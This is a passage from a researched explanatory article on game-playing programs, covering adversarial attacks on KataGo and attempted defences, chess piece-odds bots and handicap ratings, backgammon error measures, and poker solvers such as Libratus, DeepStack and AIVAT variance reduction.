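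For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. KataGo usually learned to beat each adversary quickly. But the final adversary, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's compute, won 42% of games against the final version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. A different adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

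The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and the researchers suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which lacks this local bias. At 65,536 visits, the new program still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

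All three defences increased the compute needed for an attack, but none stopped a new one. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so they think training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually protect programs against new ones. But in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

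Their newest test used the May 2024 network, so the results do not show how vulnerable later versions of KataGo are.

### Strength against a given opponent

A program's results against one opponent can be a poor guide to its strength against others. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs would put it far below. Similarly, the training that makes the queen-odds chess network a dangerous opponent for humans makes it unreliable in a normal game.

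How much a program can gain by exploiting an opponent's mistakes also depends on whether the opponent adapts. KataGo's network stayed fixed during each attack, so the same trick kept working until its developers trained a new network. People who play the odds bots can learn from one game to the next, as Restrepo did by locking the pawns and playing for a draw.

titotal's games therefore showed how well Stockfish could exploit an amateur's mistakes, which is not what its developers built it to do. They did not show the largest handicap that a chess program could give the same amateur.

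## Online handicap games and the rating value of a missing piece

Organised matches provide only a few dozen games at each handicap, mostly against masters. The Leela odds bots play anyone on Lichess, and had played 1,002,197 games by 6 December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero. About 698,000 of these were at queen odds, 96,000 at rook odds and 89,000 at knight odds. In another 14,000, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The remaining 106,000 were against LeelaPieceOdds, which lets people choose handicaps from two knights to the queen and both rooks.

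*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, charts how often people beat this last bot at each handicap. It groups the players by Lichess rating and usually separates blitz (here up to eight minutes) from rapid (up to 25).

The analyst estimated the break-even rating at each handicap by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results and finding where it crossed 50%. Too few strong players had taken part at the lightest handicaps, so the curve had to extend beyond the data there. The analyst guessed that all the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high and asked readers not to share the graph without that warning.

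Kaufman's estimates for the main bots are a better guide, because he meant them to apply to serious play. The table compares them with the project's first estimates, from early 2024. All the figures are Lichess ratings.

| Leela's handicap | Break-even rating in rapid, early 2024 | Break-even rating at 5'+3", late 2024 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2800 | 3200 |
| Rook | 2650 | 3050 |
| Queen for knight | 2250 | 2850 |
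| Queen | 1800 | 2550 |

The queen-for-knight figure in Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024) is an average over both colours. His other figures date from March 2025 and assume that Leela plays White. Only a few people have Lichess blitz ratings above 3000, so the top figures are partly guesswork.

The bots improved between the two sets of estimates, but the second set was also for faster games. In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project had already estimated the knight-odds bot's blitz rating at 3000, so about half of the bot's 400-point rise comes from the change of speed.

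With two knights missing, the bot probably breaks even in blitz against players rated somewhere between 2400 and 2900. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman (2025) reported 19 wins and three draws for the bot against players rated around 2400 or higher, mostly at two-knight odds. In March 2026, an international master rated over 2900 beat it convincingly in test games with three minutes per player plus one second per move.

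### Biases in the online games

The LessWrong analyst won a little more often than the charts suggested and suspected that the data overstate Leela's strength. One likely reason is that people who start winning regularly stop playing or switch to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one wins 70% of the time and stops after ten games, while the other wins 20% of the time and plays 90. Together they win 25% of their games, although the average of their win rates is 45%.

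People also tend to stop playing once they have learned how to beat the bot. One commenter, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds, slowly worked out what to do, and stopped after about 70 games, when their score passed 50%. The data therefore include this player's early losses but not any later games they could have won.

Leela moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace. They then play worse than in the games against humans that determined their ratings, which makes Leela look stronger. Another commenter pointed out that the games are unrated and a new one is always available, so people resign positions they would normally play on. This also raises Leela's score, because they would have saved some of those games.

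A single heavy user can skew the figures in either direction. In the chart for the handicap of a queen and two rooks, one person with more than a thousand games caused a spike in the 1400–1499 group. By July 2025 Restrepo had played 9,089 games against the queen-odds bot and won very few. Pooling all the games gives Restrepo as much weight as 9,089 people who each played once.

Some biases make Leela look weaker than it now is. Kaufman estimated that an upgrade in July 2025 added about 100 points at many of the heavier handicaps, so earlier games understate the current bot's strength. Crashes also give people a few wins they didn't earn. If the analyst's guess of a couple of hundred points is right, the biases in Leela's favour are larger. The differences between handicaps are probably more reliable than the ratings themselves, because haste and early resignations affect every handicap.

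### Converting material into rating points

When it launched LeelaPieceOdds, Leela Chess Zero published a rough formula to help people choose a handicap. It counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 4.6, a pair of bishops as 7 and a knight as 3, with each point worth about 70 Elo. The predicted difference between knight odds and queen odds is therefore

(9 − 3) × 70 = 420 Elo

In the table above, the difference is 650 points in blitz and 1,000 in the older rapid estimates. The announcement put the gap between queen odds and queen-for-knight odds at more than 400 points, but the formula predicts only 3 × 70 = 210. So 70 Elo per point is too low for these handicaps. That figure may be more accurate for the heavier handicaps, because the people who need them are weaker players.

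Kaufman's later values for the start of the game (knight 3, rook 4, queen 8) fit the blitz column well at 130 Elo per point, which puts rook odds 130 Elo below knight odds and queen odds 650 Elo below knight odds. But the team's values fit about as well at 107 Elo per point, so we can't tell from these figures which set of piece values is right.

Two-knight odds are a better test. A rook is about halfway between one knight and two on the team's scale, but much closer to one knight on Kaufman's. His break-even ratings for classical chess (2600 for a knight, 2400 for a rook and 2000 for two knights) fit his scale, though the two-knight figure is based on only five games.

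In *Human odds games*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, koedem (2019) describes the problem with having an extra rook. Komodo usually outplayed koedem at rook odds until koedem tried giving up a rook for a knight or bishop. This loses two points by the usual count, but koedem found the extra knight or bishop much easier to use than the extra rook.

An engine experiment gives some independent support to Kaufman's scale, which values a bishop and a pawn together at 4.5 and a rook at 4. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish 11 play itself with 21 different sets of missing pieces, including none, and at 20 search depths. Starting without a bishop and a pawn lowered Elo more than starting without a rook. Hintze found this surprising because the usual count values a rook one pawn higher than a bishop and a pawn together.

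But adding up piece values doesn't always work. Kaufman's values make two rooks equal to a queen, yet Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks. Kaufman thinks this may change when the developers train a network for two-rook odds.

A handicap's rating value also depends on how well the stronger player copes with it. Nakamura reached a blitz rating of about 2300 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a knight or bishop, and sometimes for a little more. That is about 1,000 points below his usual rating there. Kaufman estimated that Leela would perform at about 3200 on the same scale with a slightly larger handicap.

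### Why a missing piece matters more to better players

The rating value of a piece can vary widely with the level of play. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman had Komodo play itself about 400 times at each handicap. Without the pawn in front of its king's bishop, White performed 390 Elo points worse than Black. A missing pawn lowers performance far more in these games than in the Leela games because an engine rarely loses a one-pawn lead.

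At the other extreme are the 50 points at which Kaufman, as titotal quoted him, valued a knight between eight-year-olds. In the TalkChess discussion, koedem suggested that a handicap's value might grow with the square of the players' rating, and Kaufman agreed that this felt about right. He put a knight at 500 points in rapid games between players with an average rating of 2000, which gives

value of a knight = 500 × (average rating / 2000)²

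When an engine rated 3400 plays an international master rated 2400, their average rating is 2900 and the knight is worth about 1,050 points, close to the thousand Kaufman gives elsewhere for that level. The knight's value falls to 125 points at an average of 1000 and to 50 at an average of about 630. Kaufman called these values his best guess.

A toy model shows why the value falls so far among weak players. Suppose one player starts a knight ahead, and each side makes 40 moves, with the same chance on each move of losing a piece worth a knight. Whoever has more material at the end wins, and equal material is a draw.

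| Chance of losing a piece on each move | Expected score of the player who starts ahead | Value of the knight in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | about 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | about 315 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | about 680 |

In the top row, each player loses about four pieces a game by accident, which swamps the one extra piece at the start.

Weak players may also fail to use an advantage they keep. Blass described children who lost to him with a full set of pieces when he had only his king, a knight, a bishop and his pawns. Against the weakest children he needed only his king and pawns, because they didn't capture the pawns and let one reach the far end of the board, where it could become a queen.

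*How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate* is based on 100 million Lichess games. Players rated 1000 to 1200 were only about 8% more likely to win when they had two minor pieces (knights or bishops) for a rook, while players rated above 2200 were 35% more likely to win. Making several pieces work together evidently takes skill.

But simpler advantages, such as an extra pawn, helped weak players nearly as much as strong ones, which surprised the analyst. This seems to conflict with Kaufman's figures, though the games aren't directly comparable. These players won their extra material during the game, so they may already have been outplaying their opponents, and they had less time left to lose it. In a handicap game, the weaker player has to keep the advantage from the first move.

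Engine tests give widely different values for a knight in rating points. Giorgio (2022), in *Knight value*, set the engine Dragon to different ratings and had each version play without a knight against one rated 300 points lower. The knight was worth 205 to 270 points, with no clear trend, when the stronger version was rated between 2300 and 2700. Its value then rose steadily to about 480 points at a rating of 3000. Kaufman thought these figures were far too low. His own tests gave 900 to 1,000 points when the weaker side was rated around 2500, and he suspected that Dragon's rating settings were inaccurate.

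In Hintze's experiment, missing pieces lowered the Elo of the weakest engines more than that of average ones, the opposite of what Kaufman describes. Hintze thought this was partly due to how the ratings were calculated. Even the weakest version, which searched one ply deep, had an estimated rating of about 1600, so the experiment didn't test play as weak as a young child's. An engine rated around 1600 also makes different mistakes from a human.

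### The heaviest handicaps

Kaufman suggested that players rated below 1500 might need Leela to start without its queen and both rooks. The project's formula gives a similar answer. The three pieces are worth 18.2 points, 9.2 more than the queen alone, so removing the rooks as well should lower Leela's performance by about 640 Elo. The project put the queen-odds bot at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control, so a player would need a rating of roughly 1360 to 2060 to break even against Leela without the three pieces.

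The formula does worse when Leela is missing both bishops and both knights. These pieces are worth 13 points together, so this handicap should be only 280 Elo larger than queen odds, with a break-even rating of at least 1700. Yet one commenter on the LessWrong post, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat the bot at these odds after about nine attempts. They had given up on queen odds after several losses. A beginner should hardly ever beat a player of 1700 strength, although one win doesn't establish a break-even rating.

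The likely explanation is that Leela has only a queen and two rooks left, besides its king and pawns. Most traps need at least two pieces, such as one to attack and another to cut off the escape. At queen odds Leela starts with six pieces, which can form 15 pairs, but without its bishops and knights it has three, which can form only three pairs. Removing pieces therefore quickly reduces the possible combinations, though this count is crude because some pairs work together much better than others.

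Each trade then removes a large share of what is left. The commenter found that once Leela was down to its king and a rook, it had so few moves that a careful player could check every one for danger. A king and a rook have at most 22 moves, not counting pawn moves. The commenter expected to lose if Leela was missing only a queen and a knight, because Leela would start with two more pieces and the human would have to make more trades without blundering. This is also why titotal's trades worked against Stockfish at queen odds.

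Part of Leela's weakness at heavy handicaps may come from its training, since the bot originally used its queen-odds network for all such handicaps. But the July 2025 upgrade helped somewhat less at larger handicaps than at smaller ones, as one would expect if missing pieces limit the bot more than lack of skill does.

Leela can sometimes draw by stalemate even when it has almost no pieces left. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, which becomes more likely as that player loses pieces. The LessWrong analyst usually won once Leela was down to a couple of pieces, but carelessly let it force a stalemate a couple of times.

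## Backgammon and the bounded advantage of the better player

In backgammon, the dice give the weaker player a real chance without any handicap.

In backgammon, players take turns rolling dice to move their 15 checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. The first to move every checker off the end wins. Landing on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can block the opponent's way. Both players see the whole board, so only future rolls are unknown. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off. Before rolling, a player may also use the doubling cube to offer to double the stakes. The opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake, and a player who accepts gets the sole right to make the next double.

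### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was the first backgammon program to come close to the best human players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the program's neural network learned by playing against itself. At each turn the network estimated the outcome after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best estimate. The training procedure then adjusted the network so that its earlier estimates moved slightly towards the newest one. At the end of the game, it moved them towards the actual result instead.

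The network started out playing at random, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the checkers played at a strong intermediate level. Tesauro then added hand-made measures, such as the strength of a blockade, and the network played better than any earlier program. Tesauro thought the dice had helped by taking the network into many different positions. In Go, which has no dice, self-play left KataGo with the blind spots described earlier.

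TD-Gammon played three series of games against leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel.

| Date | Version | Opponents | Games | TD-Gammon's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1991 | 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 1992 | 2.0 | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | lost by 7 points |
| By early 1995 | 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | lost by 1 point |

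Robertie trailed throughout the last series and only got ahead in the final game.

These series were far too short to show who was better. With the doubling cube in use, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about three points, so the total over 51 games has a standard deviation of about 21 points. A program exactly as good as its opponents would lose by at least 13 points in more than a quarter of such series.

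Robertie's opinion of the moves is better evidence. After a 31-game session in October 1991, he estimated that winning 0.20 to 0.25 points per game from the program would be a good result for an expert, according to Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Books*. He put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never gets tired or careless.

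The weaker side can even win a short match. In 1979 the program BKG beat the reigning world champion in one, yet Robertie later estimated that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players. BKG's programmer, Hans Berliner, admits in an article excerpted in *Backgammon AI* that the program had luckier dice rolls, though he thought it also played very well.

### Measuring errors instead of results

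Because results are so noisy, players measure skill by the quality of decisions. A position's equity is the average number of points a player can expect to win from it. To compare two moves, a program plays out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice, which is called a rollout. If the better move averages 0.30 points, a player who chose one averaging 0.25 gave up 0.05 points of equity, regardless of later rolls.

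eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program released in 2009 that serious players use to study their games, turns these losses into a score called PR:

PR = 500 × total equity lost / number of decisions

PR stands for "performance rating", but is unrelated to the chess measure of the same name. A player with a PR of 5 loses an average of 0.01 points per decision, not counting forced and obvious moves, so a lower PR is better.

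In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996), Tesauro and Gregory Galperin graded TD-Gammon in a similar way on about 800 test positions. The program lost an average of 0.0120 points per move without looking ahead, and 0.0084 when it considered the opponent's replies. If those positions were typical of real games, the losses correspond to PRs of about 6 and 4. However, the grading relied on TD-Gammon's own rollouts, so it could have missed mistakes the program made consistently.

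Programs can measure luck too. The luck of a roll is the equity after it minus the average over all possible rolls. Douglas Zare, writing on the website Backgammon Galore, sums up the relationship in an equation:

final result − initial equity = net luck + net skill

Suppose a player starts level and wins one point after gaining 1.2 points from lucky dice. The player's net skill was therefore −0.2 points, which means their mistakes lost more points in total than their opponent's.

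Free Range Statistics' *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) applies this to about 650 online matches that the blogger had played. Luck alone predicted the winner 97.9% of the time. The difference in error rates alone predicted 65.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the two together predicted 99.7%. The 99.7% is high almost by definition, because luck and skill add up to the result. The 65% is more informative, though it comes from one player's matches and would be higher if the opponents were less evenly matched.

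Some organisations now reward good decisions directly. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body bases its top titles on PR. On one server, a player who wins the match and has the lower error rate earns 50% more rating points (Olsen, in *Backgammon Galaxy’s New Rating System*).

### The best programs and the best humans

GNU Backgammon, a free program, uses three small neural networks for different phases of the game, plus a table of exact values for common endings. Its developers first trained the networks through self-play, as Tesauro had, and then refined them using rollout results. The program also searches several turns ahead. At its strongest settings, eXtreme Gammon evaluates moves with shortened rollouts instead of a fixed-depth search.

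In 2012 Michael Depreli compared the leading programs on 500 games, using long rollouts to settle every decision on which they disagreed. eXtreme Gammon, whose website hosts the study, had a PR of 0.11 at its strongest setting, and GNU Backgammon had 0.35. Depreli used eXtreme Gammon for the rollouts, which may have favoured it, but it also made fewer errors in his 2010 study, when he used GNU Backgammon for the rollouts.

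Newer programs can play very well with hardly any search. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) applies Tesauro's method to a larger network, which also learned to use the doubling cube. eXtreme Gammon gives the network a performance rating (PR, where lower is better) of 0.80 without looking ahead and 0.29 when it looks two turns ahead, compared with 2.21 and 0.51 for GNU Backgammon.

The best humans are not far behind. Strehl reports that only two living players are Super Grand Masters, which requires a PR of 2.5 or lower, and that players generally consider a PR below about 2 superhuman. GNU Backgammon therefore plays at about the level of the best humans even without looking ahead.

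Top players still make mistakes, some of them subtle. In 2022 Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's best, played a move that won 70.9% of the time according to eXtreme Gammon, while the alternative won 67.9%. His move also led to more gammons for him and fewer for his opponent. But the alternative was better by 0.067 points because it gave him better chances to use the doubling cube.

All these PRs depend on eXtreme Gammon being right. If another program finds a better move, eXtreme Gammon counts it as an error. Strehl shows a position in which eXtreme Gammon rates a move as a blunder that loses at least 0.2 points, while PureTD's rollouts rate it as the best move by about 0.1 points. When the remaining errors are this small, it is hard to say which program is closest to perfect play.

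### How match length affects the favourite's chance

Backgammon players often play matches to a fixed number of points. In the late 1980s Kent Goulding asked his friend Larry Kaufman, probably the same Kaufman who later worked on the chess odds bots, to adapt the Elo system to such matches. The First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS) adopted the result, and most other servers now use something similar, according to Backgammon Galore. If the favourite leads by D rating points and the match is to N points, the favourite's chance of winning is

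P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

With a rating lead of 200 points, D√N/2000 is 0.1 in a one-point match, so the favourite's odds are 10^0.1, or 1.26 to 1, and the chance of winning is 56%. In a seven-point match, √N is about 2.65, which raises the odds to 1.84 to 1 and the chance to 65%. In a 25-point match, the odds are 3.16 to 1 and the chance is 76%. At that length the formula is the same as the one for chess, so a given rating lead is worth as much over the whole match as in one game of chess.

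The square root makes sense because, over many similar games, the better player's average lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. The ratio of lead to spread therefore also grows with the square root of the number of games.

Real matches don't follow the formula exactly. Free Range Statistics' *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) doubts that the square root has a strong theoretical basis, given the complications of the doubling cube. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, based on more than three million online matches, reports that the player with the lower PR wins up to about 67% of one-point matches and up to 83% of 13-point matches. By the square-root rule, a 67% chance at one point should grow to 93% at 13. The comparison is rough because both reported percentages are the tops of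 ranges, but it fits a warning on Backgammon Galore that the formula undervalues skill in one-point matches, so strong players can raise their ratings by playing only those.

### Why the advantage is bounded

A player who starts level against a perfect opponent loses, on average, exactly the points their own errors give away. In Strehl's matches between programs, each point of difference in PR was worth about 0.06 points per game. If the same rate applies to humans, a perfect program would win about 0.15 points per game from a player with a PR of 2.5. It could win more only if the human made more errors. A program might cause this by steering towards confusing positions, as the chess odds bots do, but it would benefit only if the human's extra errors lost more points than the program gave up by steering.

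Ratings give a similar result. The encyclopedia article *eXtreme Gammon* equates a PR of 0 with a rating of 2240 and a PR of 2.5 with 2162, a gap of only 78 points. Backgammon Galore quotes David Montgomery's estimate that 0.1 points per game corresponds to 40 to 50 rating points, which would make the gap 60 to 75 points. The table applies the server formula to this gap and to two larger ones.

| Favourite's rating lead | 1-point match | 7-point match | 25-point match |
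|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (perfect play against a PR of 2.5) | 52% | 56% | 61% |
| 200 | 56% | 65% | 76% |
| 400 | 61% | 77% | 91% |

A perfect program would therefore win only slightly more than half of its one-point matches against one of the best humans. More computing power can't improve those odds much, because the human makes few errors and good play can't change the dice. In chess, a weaker player this close to perfect could usually hold a draw, but backgammon has no draws, so the weaker player wins nearly half of these matches.

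The better player can win much more against opponents who make more mistakes. Free Range Statistics puts a master's chance of beating a beginner at about 75% in a one-point match and nearly 100% in matches to 11 points or more. Tesauro reports that most commercial programs of the early 1990s lost well over a point per game to world-class players. That is at least seven times what a perfect player would win per game from today's best humans.

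### Repeated games and contests held once

Over enough games, a player with even such a small edge almost always finishes ahead. With an edge of 0.15 points per game and a standard deviation of three points, the perfect player leads by an average of 15 points after 100 games. The standard deviation of the total is 30 points, so the human is still ahead about 31% of the time. After 1,600 games, the average lead is 240 points and the standard deviation is 120, so the human is ahead only about 2% of the time.

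Small differences in skill therefore take a long time to show up in ratings. Zare and Stocks (*Ratings*, 2001) calculated that even if a player's skill never changes, their rating on FIBS has a standard deviation of about 42 points. If bad luck lowers a rating by 100 points, about half the loss typically remains 120 five-point matches later. Testers can detect these differences sooner by subtracting the estimated luck from each result, which Strehl says can reduce the variance by a factor of ten or more.

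Repetition also works only if no single game outweighs the rest. In one of Strehl's tests, PureTD played ten million games against GNU Backgammon. The programs kept doubling the stake in one game until it reached about 134 million points, and that game accounted for 84% of all the points won and lost in the test. Strehl had to cap each result at 128 points to get a meaningful average.

If a one-time contest is like a single game of backgammon between strong players, its result is almost no evidence of who was better, and even the stronger side should plan for a substantial chance of losing.

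But a contest held once can contain many separate chance events. In a 25-point match, a player rated 400 points higher wins about nine times in ten, because good and bad rolls partly cancel out over many games. The weaker player would have a better chance in a single game.

Some FIBS players agree to play a match to 99 points and to keep doubling in the first game until the cube reaches 128, so that whoever wins that game wins the match. The rating formula gives a player with a 200-point lead a 91% chance of winning a 99-point match, but under this agreement the real chance is closer to 56%, the figure for a one-point match. The weaker player can't force this on an opponent, who can refuse a double, concede the game at the current stake and continue the match.

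## Poker and the number of hands needed to show skill

In poker each player has hidden cards, so the best action depends partly on what the opponent can infer from it. Backgammon players see the whole board, which lets a program look for the single best move.

Most poker research has used Texas hold'em, usually its heads-up (two-player) form. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards follow in three stages, with four rounds of betting in all. Players can fold (give up the hand), match a bet or raise it. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. One player must start each hand with a fixed bet, the big blind, and the other with half as much.

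Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizable.

### Why players must bluff at random

Suppose the pot holds one chip and only one player, the bettor, may bet one more chip. Half the time the bettor's hand is certain to win, and half the time it is certain to lose. The other player, the caller, can't tell which.

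If the bettor never bluffs, the caller should fold to every bet. The bettor then wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5 chips. If the bettor always bets, the caller should always call. The bettor then wins two chips with the good hand and loses one with the bad hand, which again averages 0.5 chips.

The bettor does better by bluffing with half of the bad hands, so that one bet in three is a bluff. The caller risks one chip to win two, so calling and folding have the same average result, and the bettor averages 0.75 chips whatever the caller does. The bluffs have to be random, because a caller who spotted a pattern would know when to call. The caller has to randomise too, calling half of the bets, which keeps the bettor from averaging more than 0.75 chips. These are the equilibrium strategies for this small game, because neither player can guarantee a better average.

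### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A full game of poker has far too many situations for anyone to work out such frequencies by hand. Most strong programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The program plays simulated hands against itself, at first choosing at random. After each hand it goes back over one player's decisions and, because it knows both sides' strategies, can calculate what every other action would have earned.

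For each action, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of what the action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

In the small game above, suppose the program bluffs with half of its bad hands against a simulated caller who always folds. A bluff earns one chip and giving up earns nothing, so the program averages half a chip with these hands. The regret for bluffing rises by 0.5 and the regret for giving up falls by 0.5, so the program bluffs more. More bluffing makes calling profitable, so the caller's regret for calling rises and it starts to call. The strategies may swing back and forth for a long time, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their averages over all the simulated hands approach an equilibrium.

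In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of CFR to solve heads-up limit hold'em almost exactly. All bets in this game have a fixed size, which limits it to between 10^13 and 10^14 decision points. A perfect opponent would win only about 1 mbb per hand on average from their program, Cepheus, though a beginner can still beat it in a single hand or evening. The researchers called the game "essentially solved" because nobody could play enough hands in a lifetime to tell Cepheus's strategy from a perfect one.

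### Solving the rest of a hand during play

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have in front of them, which raises the number of decision points to about 10^160. Early programs solved a simplified version, with only a few bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015. Moravčík and colleagues report that, in tests, such programs lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to an opponent that knew their strategies, over four times what they would have lost by always folding.

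The next programs worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand as they played it. A chess program can analyse a position without knowing how it arose, but a poker program can't, because the right play depends on which hands each player would have brought to that point. That in turn depends on how they would have played hands that never got there. Brown and Sandholm (2017) conclude in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that a program has to consider the strategy for the whole game.

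Their program Libratus starts with a rough strategy for the entire game, called the blueprint. When a hand reaches the third betting round, Libratus builds a detailed model of the remaining play. With each possible hand, the simulated opponent can either play on or accept what that hand was worth under the blueprint. Libratus solves this model with CFR. Because the opponent can always accept the blueprint value, the solution has to make playing on unattractive with as many hands as possible. If the real opponent later bets an amount missing from the model, Libratus solves a new one that includes it.

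The extra option greatly reduced the program's losses in a smaller poker game, where Brown and Sandholm could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. That opponent would win 41 mbb per hand against the blueprint alone, and 397 mbb if the program solved the final betting round on the assumption that the opponent would keep to the blueprint. With the extra option, the opponent would win 10 mbb.

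DeepStack, which Moravčík's team developed independently, recalculates its strategy for the current situation at every decision. It needs to store only the probability that it holds each possible hand and the value of each hand its opponent could hold. In the early betting rounds, it calculates play to the end of the round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand from there. Each decision takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

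### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus against professionals

The table shows the main matches. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, played at tables of six.

| Program | Date | Opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb per hand) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 | ±220 |
| DeepStack, adjusted for luck | Late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 |
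| Libratus | January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about ±80 |
| Pluribus, adjusted for luck | 2019 | 13 professionals, 5 at a time | 10,000 | 48 | ±49 |

The margin for Libratus follows from the reported P value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands were independent.

DeepStack won by more than Libratus, but against weaker opposition. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up play. Only the top three earned prizes, so players who had fallen behind had little reason to play carefully. Just 11 of the 33 completed the requested 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The best of those who finished lost an estimated 70 mbb per hand, too small a loss to rule out luck. Libratus beat all four of its opponents, who played for 20 days and shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. They looked for weaknesses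 in its strategy, but each night Libratus worked out better replies to the bet sizes they had used most.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker because the margin of error on its win rate just includes zero. Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* puts that rate at about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar. It reports that professionals consider this decisive, which it would be if the estimate were exact.

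Programs have kept improving since. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that GTO Wizard AI, made by their poker-training company, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand, give or take 41, over 150,000 hands in 2022. Slumbot had won the last annual computer poker championship, in 2018.

### How many hands it takes to show skill

Suppose a player wins w per hand on average, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of s. After n independent hands, the average total is nw and its standard deviation is s√n. The average total is therefore w√n / s standard deviations above zero. If a tester wants this to equal z standard deviations, the number of hands needed is

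n = (z × s / w)²

For the usual 95% standard, z is 1.96. DeepStack's results supply a value for s. Dividing its 220 mbb margin by 1.96 gives a standard error of 112 mbb, and multiplying by the square root of 44,852 gives about 24 big blinds per hand. For a professional who wins 50 mbb, or 0.05 big blinds, per hand,

n = (1.96 × 24 / 0.05)² ≈ 885,000 hands

In the DeepStack match, the two sides together spent about 45 seconds thinking per hand. At that pace, 885,000 hands would take about 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time play. By the same formula, the perfect backgammon player, with an edge of 0.15 points per game over one of the best humans, would need only about 1,500 games to show its skill.

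| Win rate (mbb per hand) | Example | Hands needed | Hands needed with DeepStack's luck adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a good professional | 885,000 | 28,000 |
| 91 | Claudico's opponents | 267,000 | 8,600 |
| 147 | Libratus | 102,000 | 3,300 |
| 492 | DeepStack | 9,100 | 290 |

Even these numbers of hands are too low to show skill reliably. A player whose true win rate is w has only an even chance of passing the test after n hands, because the player's actual winnings are as likely to fall below the expected amount as above it. Raising the chance to 80% requires z = 2.8, which roughly doubles the number of hands, to 1.8 million for the professional.

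The standard deviation also depends on how people bet. The P value for Libratus implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand instead of 24, which would lower the number of hands the professional needs from 885,000 to about 300,000. Claudico's match lasted 80,000 hands, and Moravčík and colleagues cite it as a case where even that many may be too few.

### How AIVAT reduces the noise

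The luck adjustment in the tables is a technique called AIVAT, which works somewhat like subtracting the luck of the dice in backgammon. Suppose a program's position is worth an average of two big blinds over all the cards that might come next, and the card that does come makes it worth ten. AIVAT subtracts the eight big blinds of luck from the result. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so even poor estimates of what a position is worth favour neither player, though they remove less noise.

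AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way, because the tester knows how often the program would have bluffed. It can't correct for a human opponent's choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that because the opponent can't see the program's cards, they would have acted the same way if the program had held a different hand. The tester can therefore also average the result over all the hands the program might have held.

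*AIVAT* (2016) reports that the technique cut the standard deviation to a third in the original tests, which reduces the number of hands needed by about nine-tenths. The reduction was larger for DeepStack because its network estimates the value of positions unusually well. The adjusted margin of error of 40 mbb implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 big blinds per hand, so a test needs about one-thirtieth as many hands.

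The adjustment can reverse an individual result. Dmitry Lesnoy won 87 mbb per hand over 3,000 hands against DeepStack, but the margin of error was 753. The adjusted estimate was a loss of 411 mbb per hand, with a margin of 138.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models have played much worse than these specialised programs. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time, including GPT-4, fell short of optimal play, though extra training on poker helped.

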